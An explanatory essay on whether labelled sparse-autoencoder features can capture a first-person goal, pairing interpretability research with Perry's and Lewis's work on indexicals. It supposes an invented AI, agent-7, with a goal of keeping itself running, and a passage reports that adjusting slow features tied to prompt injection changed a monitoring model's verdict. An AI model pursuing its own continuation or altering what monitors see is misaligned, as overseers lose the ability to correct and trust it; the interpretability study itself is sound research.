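# The essential indexical and neural concept dictionaries: can labelled features represent a first-person goal?

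## What is a concept dictionary for a neural network, and how would a goal be read from it?

A concept dictionary is a list of concepts that researchers have found in the internal activity of a neural network, each with a label in words. The networks are mostly language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Labels include "Golden Gate Bridge" and "sycophancy". Researchers build these dictionaries to learn what a model is computing, and some also hope to learn what it is trying to bring about.

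In philosophy, an indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. John Perry and David Lewis argued in 1979 that no description of a person, however complete, can replace "I" in that person's thinking. Perry called such a word an essential indexical. The labels in a concept dictionary are descriptions, so if a system had a goal about itself, such as to keep running, it is unclear whether any label could record that the goal is about itself, or whether that depends only on how the network uses its internal states.

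### Activations and features

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the numbers in the list, partly by bringing in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for each possible next token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) studies Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google in which an activation has 2,304 numbers.

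A single neuron in a network often responds to several unrelated concepts, and one concept affects many neurons, so interpreting a network one neuron at a time rarely works. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual explanation as two hypotheses. The first is that a network represents a concept as a direction among its activations, meaning a fixed set of proportions among their values. The second, called superposition, is that a network can represent many more concepts than it has activations, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles. Researchers call a direction a feature when they take it to stand for one concept.

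### The sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its first layer, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes a strength fᵢ for every feature i:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights, eᵢ·x measures how far x points along them, cᵢ is a constant, and the maximum turns negative results into zero. The second layer, the decoder, then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions:

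x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, and b is a constant list. Training adjusts all the weights and constants so as to make a loss small, on average over many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty on feature strength, weighted by λ, which encourages the autoencoder to rebuild each activation from few features. The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking every strength and stretching every direction to match. Templeton and colleagues used this version. Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features; Bhalla and colleagues keep an average of twenty per token.

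In an invented example, each activation has only two numbers and the dictionary has three features, "agent-7" (the name of some AI system), "shutdown" and "weather". Their directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, and all the constants are zero. At some token in a sentence about shutting down agent-7, the activation is (3, 2). The encoder gives 3 for "agent-7", 2 for "shutdown", and for "weather" 3 × (−0.6) + 2 × (−0.8) = −3.4, which becomes 0. The decoder returns 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 2), so the error is zero, and with λ at 0.1 the loss is 0.5. In a weather forecast, the activation might be (−1.2, −1.6). The encoder then gives 2 for "weather" and 0 for the other two features, and the error is again zero.

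Three concepts can fit into two numbers this way only if those that interfere with each other are rarely active together. "Agent-7" at 3 and "weather" at 2 would add up to (1.8, −1.6), and the encoder would return 1.8 and 0.2 instead of 3 and 2. Superposition depends on most concepts being absent most of the time, which is why it makes sense to penalize activity when searching for features.

Real dictionaries are larger and less exact. Templeton and colleagues built three for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in 2024. The largest had about 34 million features, about 65 per cent of which were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Up to 35 per cent was therefore not captured, and nobody has shown that goals are not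 represented in that part.

### Where the labels come from, and how to test them

Training yields directions without names, so researchers usually use another model to label them. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, for instance, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) showed Claude the 25 examples that activate a feature most strongly and had it write a description. Such a label summarises what activates the feature. Researchers can also label a feature by its effect on the output, which they find by raising its strength while the model is running and reading the resulting text.

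*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) connects these two methods with two old ideas about how an internal state gets its content. The first is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, which depends on its causes. The second is that a state's content depends on its use, meaning the processing and behaviour it drives. A state's causes and effects together make up its causal role. Most philosophers now think a full theory needs both ideas, because information works well for perception but poorly for abstract concepts such as democracy, while use often leaves several interpretations open.

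An intervention changes a feature inside a running network to see how the network's behaviour changes. Templeton and colleagues require two things of a label: that the concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is active, and that intervening on the feature has effects that fit the label. The Golden Gate Bridge feature does well on both. Its strongest activations are nearly all mentions of the bridge, though weaker ones include other bridges and tourist sights, and when researchers amplified it, Claude began to talk about the bridge obsessively. They had more trouble measuring whether a feature is active *whenever* its concept is present. This property is the main concern for anyone hoping to read goals, because without it an inactive feature is no evidence that the goal is absent.

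Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, devised a stricter test. They gave GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The continuation is determined by who gives, who receives, and whose name comes first. Because they knew these facts for every sentence, they could choose features whose descriptions mentioned, say, the recipient, edit those features, and check whether the model's preference between the names changed as the descriptions implied. With some autoencoders trained on such sentences, they could edit the facts about as effectively as with a dictionary they had computed using the known facts. They also cite an older complaint that the strongest examples can mislead a labeller,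 since a feature may look consistent in its top 25 texts and much less so in the thousands below.

### Why a list of active concepts is not yet a goal

A goal here is a state that, together with a system's beliefs, selects its actions. This definition rests on Chalmers's principle that a system desires something, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. The definition is deliberately broad. A thermostat set to 70 degrees has a goal in this sense, which does not settle whether it has a mind.

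Even this thin notion of a goal requires more information than a dictionary lists. Chalmers distinguishes concepts from propositions, which are true or false, and both from attitudes, such as believing, wanting or supposing a proposition. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to. Even if we knew the proposition, it could be a goal or only a prediction. The list doesn't show who is to do what to whom, or whether anyone wants it. In the invented dictionary, "agent-7" at 3 and "shutdown" at 2 would fit an order to shut agent-7 down, a plan to prevent that, a report that it happened, or a case where agent-7 is shutting down something else.

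A larger dictionary with features for whole propositions might partly solve this problem. Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary with separate entries for Mary as recipient and Mary as giver, and the sum of three such entries and an average came close to the model's actual activation. But they used a single sentence pattern and chose the roles in advance. Chalmers grants that some features may stand for propositions (one found in Claude reportedly marks unsafe code), but he argues that there are far too many propositions for each to have its own feature. He concludes that the network must have some way of binding concepts together, and that the dictionary would have to be combined with a method for detecting that binding. He also allows that some features might stand for attitudes, though he found no clear sign of them in the dictionaries published at the time.

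Labels that name a kind of behaviour need particular care. A "sycophancy" feature that is active when the model flatters its user may reflect an aim to flatter, or only a tendency to do so in a model that represents no such aim. People, too, can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. Templeton and colleagues make a similar point about their deception features, since knowing about lies is different from telling them.

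The closest example of editing a goal through a dictionary comes from robotics. In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) worked with a model that controls a simulated robot from written instructions. They replaced the features of one goal word with those of another, leaving the instruction unchanged, and the robot's goal changed accordingly in 15 of 20 runs. This is good evidence that features can influence what a system pursues, but weaker evidence that any feature represents *wanting*, because the swapped features belonged to a word already in the position from which the model takes its task. Perales Valdes and Garg also point out that sparse autoencoders were not necessary, since editing the raw activations at the goal word worked too.

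### Goals last longer than tokens

A goal stays in force throughout a task, including at the many tokens that have nothing to do with the goal, but a standard sparse autoencoder processes each token's activation separately. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026) show that using its loss amounts to assuming that the concepts at one token are independent of those at every other, and that a text needs about as many concepts per token at its end as at its start. In the two models they measured, the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80 per cent of the variance in an activation, and activations became richer as the text went on. Bhalla and colleagues also attribute the shallowness of many features, such as one labelled "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences", to this failure to account for sequence.

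Several groups have tried to make dictionaries account for context beyond a single token. Bhalla and colleagues set aside a fifth of the features for high-level content and added a loss term that encourages these features to stay similar from one token to the next. When they joined a passage of Newton in Latin, a genetics question and part of the Bhagavad Gita, the most active of these features changed where one text met the next, while those of an ordinary dictionary switched on and off throughout. Lubana and colleagues split each activation into a part that the context predicts and a part that is new, and required sparsity only of the new part. Der and colleagues averaged the activations over a whole turn of a conversation before training. For a reply stating that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, their features included "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number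 puzzles", while the token-by-token features represented digits and arithmetic but not the fact that the answer was wrong.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training decide how long each feature should last. Every feature has a running state, which at each token becomes

new state = ρ × old state + (1 − ρ) × current strength

with a separate ρ for each feature. If a feature fires once and ρ is 0.9, less than a tenth of the trace is left after 22 tokens. At 0.999, the highest value they allow, 70 per cent is left after 350. Most features turn out to be fast. The slowest one per cent keep track of the subject of a text almost as well as features that the researchers picked with the subject labels in view.

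The features that last long enough to be goals, however, seem to have vaguer labels. In Gemma-2-2B, automatically written labels scored 0.89 for the fast features of Luo and colleagues and 0.79 for the slow ones. The turn-level features of Der and colleagues described a text more fully, but a judge using their labels to pick the right text out of ten succeeded 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent with the best token-level list.

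No one has yet used slow features to find a goal. So far, they have been shown to track topic, style and context. Luo and colleagues came closest with prompt injection, where someone hides a malicious instruction in material that an AI agent reads. Slow features still carried a signal of the injection hundreds of tokens later, and adjusting them changed the verdict of a separate model that was monitoring the agent. Luo and colleagues did not show any effect on the agent's own actions.

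Looking for a state that persists may also be a mistake. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter coding model with several sub-tasks in its prompt. They used no dictionary, working instead with attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. A small set of heads carried the next sub-task before the model began to write it, and transplanting this signal into another programming language triggered the same operation there in up to 96 per cent of cases. Yet the model could hardly have been carrying the signal forward, because each step from one token to a later one uses up a layer. The signal became readable only around layer 40 of 64, which leaves at most 24 steps, while the sub-goals lasted well beyond 30 tokens. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly recomputes its goal by comparing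 the task description with the progress so far. When they changed what a wider set of heads took from the task description, the model switched to the substituted sub-task about 94 per cent of the time.

If that holds more widely, the prompt's text is what persists, and a token-by-token dictionary is less badly suited to reading goals than its critics suppose, provided it covers the right components at the right moments. But these prompts stated the sub-tasks explicitly. A goal that a model acquired in training, and that isn't stated in the prompt, might work quite differently.

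### "I" and "agent-7"

Suppose that researchers solve all of this, and their dictionary marks roles and attitudes, follows a goal over a long text, and shows that agent-7 has a goal about the continued running of agent-7. They could still label this goal in two ways. "That agent-7 keeps running" describes a goal about a named system, which anyone might have, including agent-7's operators. "That I keep running" describes a first-person goal, whose satisfaction depends on what happens to whoever has it. A second system, agent-8, would work to keep agent-7 running if it had the first goal, but to keep itself running if it had the second. In agent-7, however, both goals call for keeping the same system running, and the texts that activate the feature, mostly about agent-7 and the threat of a shutdown, would fit either label.

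## Why can no description of the shopper replace "I"?

The two labels for agent-7's goal differ only in whether they refer to agent-7 by name or as "I". Perry (1979) argued in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* that in human thought this difference can determine what someone does, even when both terms refer to the same person.

Perry's main example is a story about himself. He once followed a trail of sugar on a supermarket floor around a tall counter, hoping to find the shopper with the torn sack and tell him that he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with every lap, but Perry never caught up. Finally he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart, so he stopped and straightened it.

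Perry had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He seems to have stopped because he came to believe something he would have put as "I am making a mess". On the traditional view, a belief is a relation between a person and a proposition, which is true or false no matter who considers it. The words "I am making a mess" don't identify a proposition by themselves, because they would have been false if another shopper had said them. If the traditional view is right, Perry should have come to believe some more complete proposition. He goes through the candidates and argues that none explains what he did.

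### The replacement test

Suppose Perry had said that he stopped because he came to believe that John Perry was making a mess. Most people would accept this explanation, but only because they assume he knows his own name. If he had forgotten it, he could have believed the same thing and gone on following the trail. To complete the explanation, he would have to add "and I believe that I am John Perry", which brings "I" back. Perry points out that believing "de Gaulle is making a mess" would explain his stopping equally well if he also believed that he was de Gaulle, so it makes no difference to the explanation that "John Perry" is really his name.

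The same goes for any other name or description A:

"A is making a mess" explains why he stopped only together with "I am A".

Replacing the "I" in "I am A" with a further description B doesn't help, because "B is A" explains nothing unless the shopper also believes "I am B". A chain of descriptions still needs an "I" at the end, however long it is. Perry calls the indexical essential because replacing it either destroys the explanation or leaves it dependent on an unstated assumption.

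The same is true of "now". A professor wants to be on time for a department meeting that he knows begins at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office, and then he suddenly gets up and leaves. He believed all morning that the meeting started at noon, so that belief can't explain why he moved when he did. He got up because he came to believe that it was starting *now*. In Perry's other example, a hiker is lost in a wilderness he wrote a guidebook about. He knows which trail leads out from Gilmore Lake, but he sets off only when he comes to believe that *this* is the trail and *that* is the lake.

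Perry uses the term "locating beliefs" for beliefs about who one is, where one is and what time it is. Two lost campers might believe every sentence in the same guidebook and still disagree about where they are. A longer guidebook wouldn't necessarily reveal their disagreement if it contained no indexicals.

The philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda found this pattern before Perry, who credits him with making many of the same points in papers from 1966 to 1968. Castañeda studied reports about other people, such as "The editor of *Soul* knows that he himself is a millionaire". Shigeta (2010), in *The Irreducibility of the Indexical 'I'*, sets out Castañeda's argument that no name or description can replace "he himself" in this report. Suppose the board of *Soul* has just appointed a man as editor without his knowledge, and he reads in the newspaper that the editor has inherited two million dollars.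 He knows that the editor is a millionaire, but not that he himself is. Suppose instead that he has two million dollars in the bank and thinks the penniless Dr Jones is still editor. Then he knows that he himself is a millionaire, but not that the editor is. Since he can know either one without the other, neither statement can be an abbreviation of the other.

### A concept that fits only the thinker

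A defender of the traditional view could say that "I" is a shortcut. On this account, whenever Perry thinks about himself, he has in mind some concept that fits only him, and this concept completes the proposition. The concept can differ from one thought to the next, which would explain why nobody can find a general replacement for "I".

Perry supposes that in the supermarket he was thinking of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi. The replacement test applies to this description too, because believing that this philosopher was making a mess explains his stopping only if he also believed that he was that philosopher. The description might also be wrong. If he had shaved and gone to an A&P instead, but forgotten both, it would be false that the bearded philosopher in the Safeway was making a mess, but his belief that he himself was making a mess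 would still be true. Sometimes a person may have no such description at all, as when someone thinks that it is now time to rake the leaves without having a description that fits only the present moment.

David Kaplan, whose work on indexicals Perry drew on, gives a further reason to doubt that "I" depends on a private concept. In *Demonstratives* (1977), he imagines identical twins, Castor and Pollux, whose upbringing has made their mental lives exactly alike. If Castor has a special concept of himself, Pollux has the same one. So if "I" referred to whoever fitted that concept, neither twin could use "I" to distinguish himself from the other. If both were deceiving themselves and the concept fitted neither of them, both might even refer to a third person.

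### Belief about the person, however described

Another repair replaces the concept of the person with the person himself in what is believed. Philosophers call this *de re* belief, meaning belief about the thing itself. If Patrick thinks the dean is wise, and the dean lives next door to Frank, we can say Patrick believes Frank's neighbour to be wise, even if Patrick has never met Frank. In reporting the belief this way, we specify whom it is about but leave open how Patrick thinks of the dean.

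Perry accepts that his belief in the supermarket was about John Perry in this sense, but denies that this explains why he stopped. Suppose there are mirrors at the ends of the aisle. He sees a reflection of a reflection of himself, takes it for the other shopper, and says, truly, "He is making a mess". He believes of John Perry that he is making a mess, but he speeds up instead of stopping.

This is probably the most telling case in the paper, because the belief is true and about the right person, yet it leads Perry to do the opposite of what he does when he realises that the person is himself.

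Castañeda had a similar dispute with the logician Jaakko Hintikka, who wanted to analyse "a knows that he himself is F" as

∃x (x = a and *a* knows that x is F)

In words, there is someone who is in fact *a*, and *a* knows that person to be F. Castañeda replied with the example of Quintus, a soldier with amnesia who becomes fascinated by a war hero and writes the authoritative biography of him. Quintus knows who the hero is better than almost anyone, but he doesn't know that he himself is the hero. Hintikka objected that really knowing who someone is should include being able to pick him out in person, and Castañeda answered that Quintus could do this too.

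Shigeta thinks that Hintikka's standard was too vague for this answer to settle the matter, so he gives Quintus as much knowledge as possible. Cameras follow Quintus everywhere, a newspaper called the *Quintus Times* reports everything he does, and he reads every issue. Quintus would normally notice that the reports matched his own life, so Shigeta adds that Quintus's memories of his own actions become false soon after he acts. Shigeta admits that this couldn't happen in practice, but Hintikka's analysis is a claim about what logically follows from what, so a consistent counterexample would refute it, however far-fetched.

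### Propositions true for a person at a time

Perhaps, then, what Perry came to believe isn't true or false absolutely. Logicians already had a way of handling this for time, on which "Elizabeth is Queen of England" is true in 1960 and false in 1940. One can extend it to persons by treating a proposition as a function that takes a person and a time and returns a truth value:

"I am making a mess" is true for person *a* at time *t* if and only if *a* is making a mess at *t*.

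No concept is missing from this proposition, and everyone who says the sentence expresses the same proposition. Perry objects that a person who believes it must believe it to be true *for someone*. Another shopper, or anyone who has read his paper, could also believe that it was true for Perry at the time, but that belief wouldn't make them check their own carts.

Perry seems special because he is both the believer and the person for whom the proposition is true, but this isn't enough either. Suppose the professor has written "My meeting starts now" on his board, and has believed for hours that the sentence is true for him at noon. When noon comes, he holds the belief at the time for which he takes the sentence to be true, yet this gives him no reason to move. He also has to realise that it is now noon. If that realisation is just belief in another proposition of the same kind, we can again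 ask for whom, and at what time, he believes it to be true.

This objection works only if believing such a proposition means believing that it is true for some person at some time. David Lewis, in a rival solution also from 1979, keeps similar objects of belief but rejects that account of what believing them means.

### Propositions that only one person can grasp

One could also conclude that Perry came to believe a proposition that only he can grasp. Likewise, the proposition that the professor expresses by "The meeting starts now" would be available only at noon. Later we could refer to it as whatever he expressed at noon, but we couldn't express it.

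Gottlob Frege, who gave the traditional view its classic form, seems to have accepted something like this. He wrote that everyone is aware of himself in a "particular and primitive way" not open to anybody else. Castañeda also came to think that other people can't quite express what someone thinks with "I". According to Orilia and Rapaport, in *Thought, Language, and Ontology*, he first held that in "Tom believes that he himself is happy", the words after "that" express exactly the proposition that Tom expresses by "I am happy". Later, after Robert Adams pressed him on the point, he held that they express a different proposition, the closest to Tom's that another speaker can express.

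Perry says he has no conclusive argument against these private propositions. But he believes that everyone shares a single world, without countless private perspectives added to it, and he doesn't think essential indexicals force him to give up that belief. His case against private propositions therefore depends on whether he can explain the shopper's behaviour without them.

Kaplan suggests why it is tempting to think that each person has a special picture of himself that nobody else could have. Only Castor can refer to Castor as "I", but it doesn't follow that he has such a picture. In the same way, only someone at the exact centre of the Sahara can call that place "here", but the place may look like any other stretch of sand.

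### What is believed, and the state of believing it

Perry's solution is to distinguish what a person believes from the belief state, the inner condition the person is in when believing it. Theories of belief had assumed that the two always go together, so that people in the same state believe the same thing. Perry denies this and holds that it is the state that explains action.

He illustrates this with a true-false exam that the lost author takes before and after working out where he is. His answer to "Mt. Tallac is higher than either of the Maggie Peaks" stays the same, but his answer to "That is Gilmore Lake in front of me" changes from "false" or "unsure" to "true". Lost campers all over the wilderness then take the same exam. Those who mark "This is Gilmore Lake" as true have something in common that helps to predict what they will do. If they have the guidebook and want to leave, they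 will take the path up the mountain from the lake in front of them. These campers are in the same state but do not share a belief, because they are standing at different lakes and there is no single lake that they all believe to be Gilmore Lake.

The supermarket cases can be laid out in the same way:

| Person | Sentence that fits the belief state | What the person believes | What the person does |
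|---|---|---|---|
| Perry, misled by the mirrors | "He is making a mess" | Of Perry, that he is making a mess | Speeds up |
| Perry, after realising | "I am making a mess" | Of Perry, that he is making a mess | Stops and checks his cart |
| Another shopper with a torn sack, after realising | "I am making a mess" | Of that other shopper, that he is making a mess | Stops and checks his cart |

Perry believes the same thing before and after he realises who the shopper is, but his state changes and his behaviour changes with it. The other shopper has a different belief but is in the same state as Perry and acts the same way.

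People usually have to change their state to keep the same belief. The professor believes throughout that the meeting begins at noon, but before noon he thinks "The meeting will begin" and prepares, at noon he thinks "The meeting is beginning" and leaves, and afterwards he thinks "The meeting has begun" and apologises. Rip Van Winkle sleeps for twenty years and wakes up in the same states he fell asleep in, so many of his beliefs are now false, including the belief that he is a young man.

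Perry says that a belief state leads to an action only in combination with normal desires and the person's other belief states. Circumstances also matter. A professor down the hall who thinks "The meeting is starting now" will go to it, while one who is across campus will curse and feel guilty.

This account also preserves part of the idea that first-person thoughts are private. Other people can believe that John Perry is making a mess, and they can also be in the state that goes with "I am making a mess". But only Perry can have that belief by being in that state.

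### Character and content

Perry's distinction has the same structure as one that Kaplan had drawn for language. Kaplan separates the content of a sentence, which is what someone says by using it on a particular occasion, from its character, which is the rule that fixes the content on each occasion. The rule for "I" is that it refers to whoever is speaking or writing. The two work in sequence:

character: context of use → content

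content: possible world → truth value

When Perry says "I am making a mess", the sentence's character takes him and the time as inputs and gives the content that Perry is making a mess at that time. That content is true in the actual world. If someone says "You are making a mess" to Perry at the same time, the character is different but the content is the same.

Kaplan applies this to thought by treating content as what a person thinks and character as how it is presented. In an example he takes from an earlier paper by Perry, two people who each think "A bear is about to attack me" think different things under the same character, and both curl up and keep still. If both think that the bear is about to attack one of them, they think the same thing under different characters, and the one in danger curls up while the other runs for help. Castor and Pollux illustrate the same distinction without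 any difference in behaviour. Each thinks "My brother was born before I was", and although their mental states are exactly alike, they think different things, and only Castor is right.

Perry says that his theory resembles Kaplan's because he reached it by using earlier versions of Kaplan's distinction to try to solve Castañeda's problem. But Kaplan's theory is about words, whose characters are fixed by linguistic conventions, and a belief state isn't a word. Perry connects belief states to language by saying that, at least for articulate and sincere adults, one sign of being in a given state is being disposed to say the matching sentence.

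Calado Barbosa and Perini-Santos (2022), in *For Their Eyes Only*, object to this connection. To be disposed to say something is to be disposed to perform a speech act, and people don't usually comment on what they are doing. A man who remembers a doctor's appointment while walking with a friend will say so, because he owes his friend an explanation for leaving. The shopper, alone with his cart, could just straighten the sack. They suggest that if he does say "I am making a mess", he is probably talking to himself to save face in front of anyone who might be watching. This is a good reason not to define the state by what people are disposed to say, but it doesn't undermine the distinction between the state and the belief.

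Perry later denied, in *On Knowing Who I Am* (2023), that he had ever claimed that indexicals are essential to thought and action, a question he had also discussed in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022). He says his point was about what indexicals contribute to explanations. When a chicken sees a kernel of corn in front of her, she walks forward and pecks, and she is the one who gets fed. The same state and movements would feed any other chicken, and no chicken needs a word or symbol for "I". Perry also retells the story of Quintus with a soldier called Elwood, who can't tell which name on a list is his but still knows whose mouth to put food in when a nurse brings it to him. If Perry is right, a system could have first-person beliefs even if its concept dictionary contained no feature labelled "I".

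In all these cases, people's beliefs change while their desires stay the same. The professor wants to be on time throughout, and Perry stops because he doesn't want to make a mess. Perry's desire seems to be about himself in the same way as the belief that makes him stop, since someone who only wanted John Perry not to make a mess would also have to know that he was John Perry before checking his own cart.

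## What makes a goal first-personal?

Lewis (1979) argued in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* that some desires, like some beliefs, concern the person who has them in a way that no proposition captures. Philosophers call such attitudes *de se*, Latin for "about oneself". Lewis therefore denied that to want something is always to want a proposition to be true. If it were, Perry's wanting not to make a mess would be wanting it to be true that John Perry makes no mess, and "I" would matter only to the beliefs he needs in order to get what he wants.

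Lewis uses "proposition" to mean the set of possible worlds where the proposition is true. A possible world is a complete way things could be, including its entire history. Believing a proposition means thinking that you live in one of the worlds in the set, and wanting it to be true means wanting to live in one of them. Lewis doesn't object to philosophers using the word for something more like a sentence, which might contain an indexical.

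### The two gods

Lewis imagines two gods who live in the same world and know exactly which world it is, so they know every proposition that is true there. One lives on top of the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on top of the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. But neither god knows which of the two he is. Lewis suggests that they might see every part of their world equally well, and so be unable to tell where they are looking from.

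The god on the tallest mountain already knows every true proposition, but he would still learn something if he found out where he lives. What he would learn therefore can't be a true proposition. The gods are a cleaner test than Perry's shopper, who probably also didn't know some ordinary facts, such as whose cart held the torn sack.

Haecceitists believe that two worlds can be alike in every quality and differ only in which individual is which. They might say that besides the gods' world, W, there is a world V that differs only in that the gods have traded places. A god who doesn't know which mountain he is on would then not know whether he is in W or V, so he would be missing a proposition after all.

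Lewis replies that V makes no difference. Suppose V exists, and the god on the tallest mountain knows that he is in W. He still doesn't know which of the two mountains in W he is on. He even knows the proposition he would express by saying "I am on the tallest mountain", because it is true in W. But if he were the other god, the same words would express a different proposition, which is false in W. Since he doesn't know which god he is, he doesn't know which proposition his sentence expresses.

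Robert Stalnaker defended the haecceitist analysis in 1981. Feit and Capone (2013) explain in *The Problem of De Se Attitudes* that he denied Lewis could simply stipulate that the god knows he is in W, because on Stalnaker's account knowing this is the same as knowing which mountain he is on. Feit and Capone mention a doubt about this. We can name the gods TM and CM, after their mountains in W, so that W is the world where TM is on the tallest mountain. Even if TM knows that TM is there, it seems he would know where he himself is only if he also knows that he is TM. This is Perry's replacement test again, with "I am TM" in place of "I am A", and it seems to me the main obstacle to Stalnaker's answer.

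Lewis discusses Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac invented by Perry, who is lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads his own biography and a detailed account of the library without realising who or where he is. The more he reads, the fewer worlds he might be living in, but he can't learn from the books alone where he is in any of those worlds. He can work it out only by combining what he reads with what he sees around him, and his belief that *he* is seeing it is already first-personal. Lewis did not conclude from this that impersonal knowledge is defective.

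Lewis compares such books to a map without a "you are here" dot. Leaving out the dot doesn't make the map false, the way leaving out the railways would, but you can't tell from the map where you are. Likewise, a report that agent-7 is working to keep agent-7 running can be accurate without settling whether the goal is first-personal, and it misleads only readers who assume that it does settle this.

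### Wanting to be one of the gods

Many everyday desires look first-personal, such as wanting to be healthy or to visit Swindon. But perhaps everyone who has such a desire also wants some proposition to be true, and that desire could replace the first-personal one. Lewis uses the gods again to show that this needn't be so.

Suppose the gods want to live in exactly the world they live in. They want every proposition to have the truth value it has there, so their desires about propositions could not be more specific. Yet neither of them much cares which god he is. If one of them came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want more than he did before, even though there would be no further proposition for him to want to be true and his beliefs could stay the same.

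Desires can depend on the time in the same way. When Lewis wrote the paper, he was reading applications for graduate admissions and looking forward to sitting by the fire the following Wednesday, glad that the job was over. He already knew that he lived in a world where the work takes up certain days and not others, and that would still be true on Wednesday. He wanted to be located at a time after the work.

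### Centred worlds

Lewis proposes that what we want is always a property, which he treats as the set of all possible individuals that have it. An equivalent formulation uses centred worlds, an idea he takes from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Quine considered a cat that is running from a dog and wants to get onto a roof. The set of worlds where the cat is on the roof doesn't clearly capture what it wants. Some worlds contain many similar cats, with one on a roof like this one and another in a dog's jaws, and it is unclear whether the cat wants such a world or fears it.

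Quine suggested marking a point in each world as its centre. The cat wants the centred worlds where the cat at the centre is safely on a roof, and fears those where the cat at the centre is in the dog's jaws. A world with one cat safely on a roof and another in the dog's jaws belongs to both sets, but with a different centre in each. Quine eventually gave up the idea. Lewis suggested marking an inhabitant instead, in case two cats could occupy the same place. He handled time by treating the inhabitant as a momentary stage of a person, which has the same effect as also marking a time.

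An invented example with two AI systems, A and B, shows how this works for goals. In world w1 only A runs, and in world w2 only B runs. Both systems exist in both worlds, because the one that isn't running is still in storage. Leaving time aside, there are four centred worlds:

| Centred world | "That I run" | "That A runs" |
|---|---|---|
| (w1, A) | yes | yes |
| (w1, B) | no | yes |
| (w2, A) | no | no |
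| (w2, B) | yes | no |

The two goals are therefore different sets:

"that I run" = {(w1, A), (w2, B)}

"that A runs" = {(w1, A), (w1, B)}

A proposition is either true or false in a world for everyone, so it includes all of that world's inhabitants or none of them. "That A runs" includes both systems in w1 and neither in w2, so the set of worlds {w1} describes it equally well. "That I run" includes one system from each world, so no set of worlds corresponds to it. Even in this small example, most contents are of this kind. The four centred worlds form 2⁴ = 16 sets, but the two worlds form only 2² = 4, which leaves 12 contents that match no proposition.

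If both systems have the goal "that I run", w1 satisfies A's and w2 satisfies B's. If both have the goal "that A runs", w1 satisfies both. When A is at the centre, the same worlds satisfy either goal, as with the two labels for agent-7's goal. But the two goals can lead A to act differently if it is mistaken or unsure which system it is, and a test could use this.

Lewis applies his scheme to every desire, including those that we could describe with propositions. Wanting A to run becomes wanting to inhabit a world where A runs. He compares a saintly crusader, who wants to live in a world without avoidable misery, with a snob, who wants to live in a better part of town. The crusader's desire is about which possible world he is in, while the snob's is about where he is within a world. In this sense all goals concern the location of whoever has them, but the term "first-person goal" refers only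 to those, such as "that I run", that some inhabitants of a world can satisfy while others do not.

Decision theory needs little adjustment to handle centred worlds. An agent assigns a probability and a utility to each centred world instead of each world, then chooses the action with the highest expected utility as usual. Suppose Lingens has nearly found his way out. He knows from the books that one amnesiac is lost in the library at Stanford and another in Widener, Harvard's library, and that he is one of the two. Either he is on the sixth floor at Stanford and should go down, or he is on a low floor of Widener and should go up.

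Consider a world where both amnesiacs go down. The one at Stanford gets out and the one at Widener doesn't, so Lingens can't give this world a single value. It is good if he is the man at Stanford and bad if he is the man at Widener. If he thinks there is a 0.7 chance that he is at Stanford (the numbers are invented), and getting out is worth 1 and staying lost 0, then:

going down: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

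going up: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3

He should go down. The calculation works because it treats the two positions in one world as separate possibilities, which a theory based only on propositions can't do.

### Heimson, who thinks he is Hume

Another of Perry's characters, Heimson, is a madman who believes he is the philosopher David Hume. Lewis supposes that Heimson's head matches Hume's in every way relevant to what he believes. Hume also believed he was Hume, and he was right, whereas Heimson is wrong. If they believed the same proposition, they would both be right or both be wrong, because they live in the same world.

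A further problem is that Heimson could not have been Hume, so the proposition that he is Hume is true in no possible world. It seems wrong to say that he believes an impossible proposition, since his mistake isn't like getting a sum wrong. Both problems disappear if he instead ascribes a property to himself. Hume and Heimson each ascribe to themselves the property of being Hume, which is a possible property, but only Hume has it. Lewis finds the same pattern in desire. He might want to be a poached egg, and although he could not have been one, the property he would want is one that poached eggs have.

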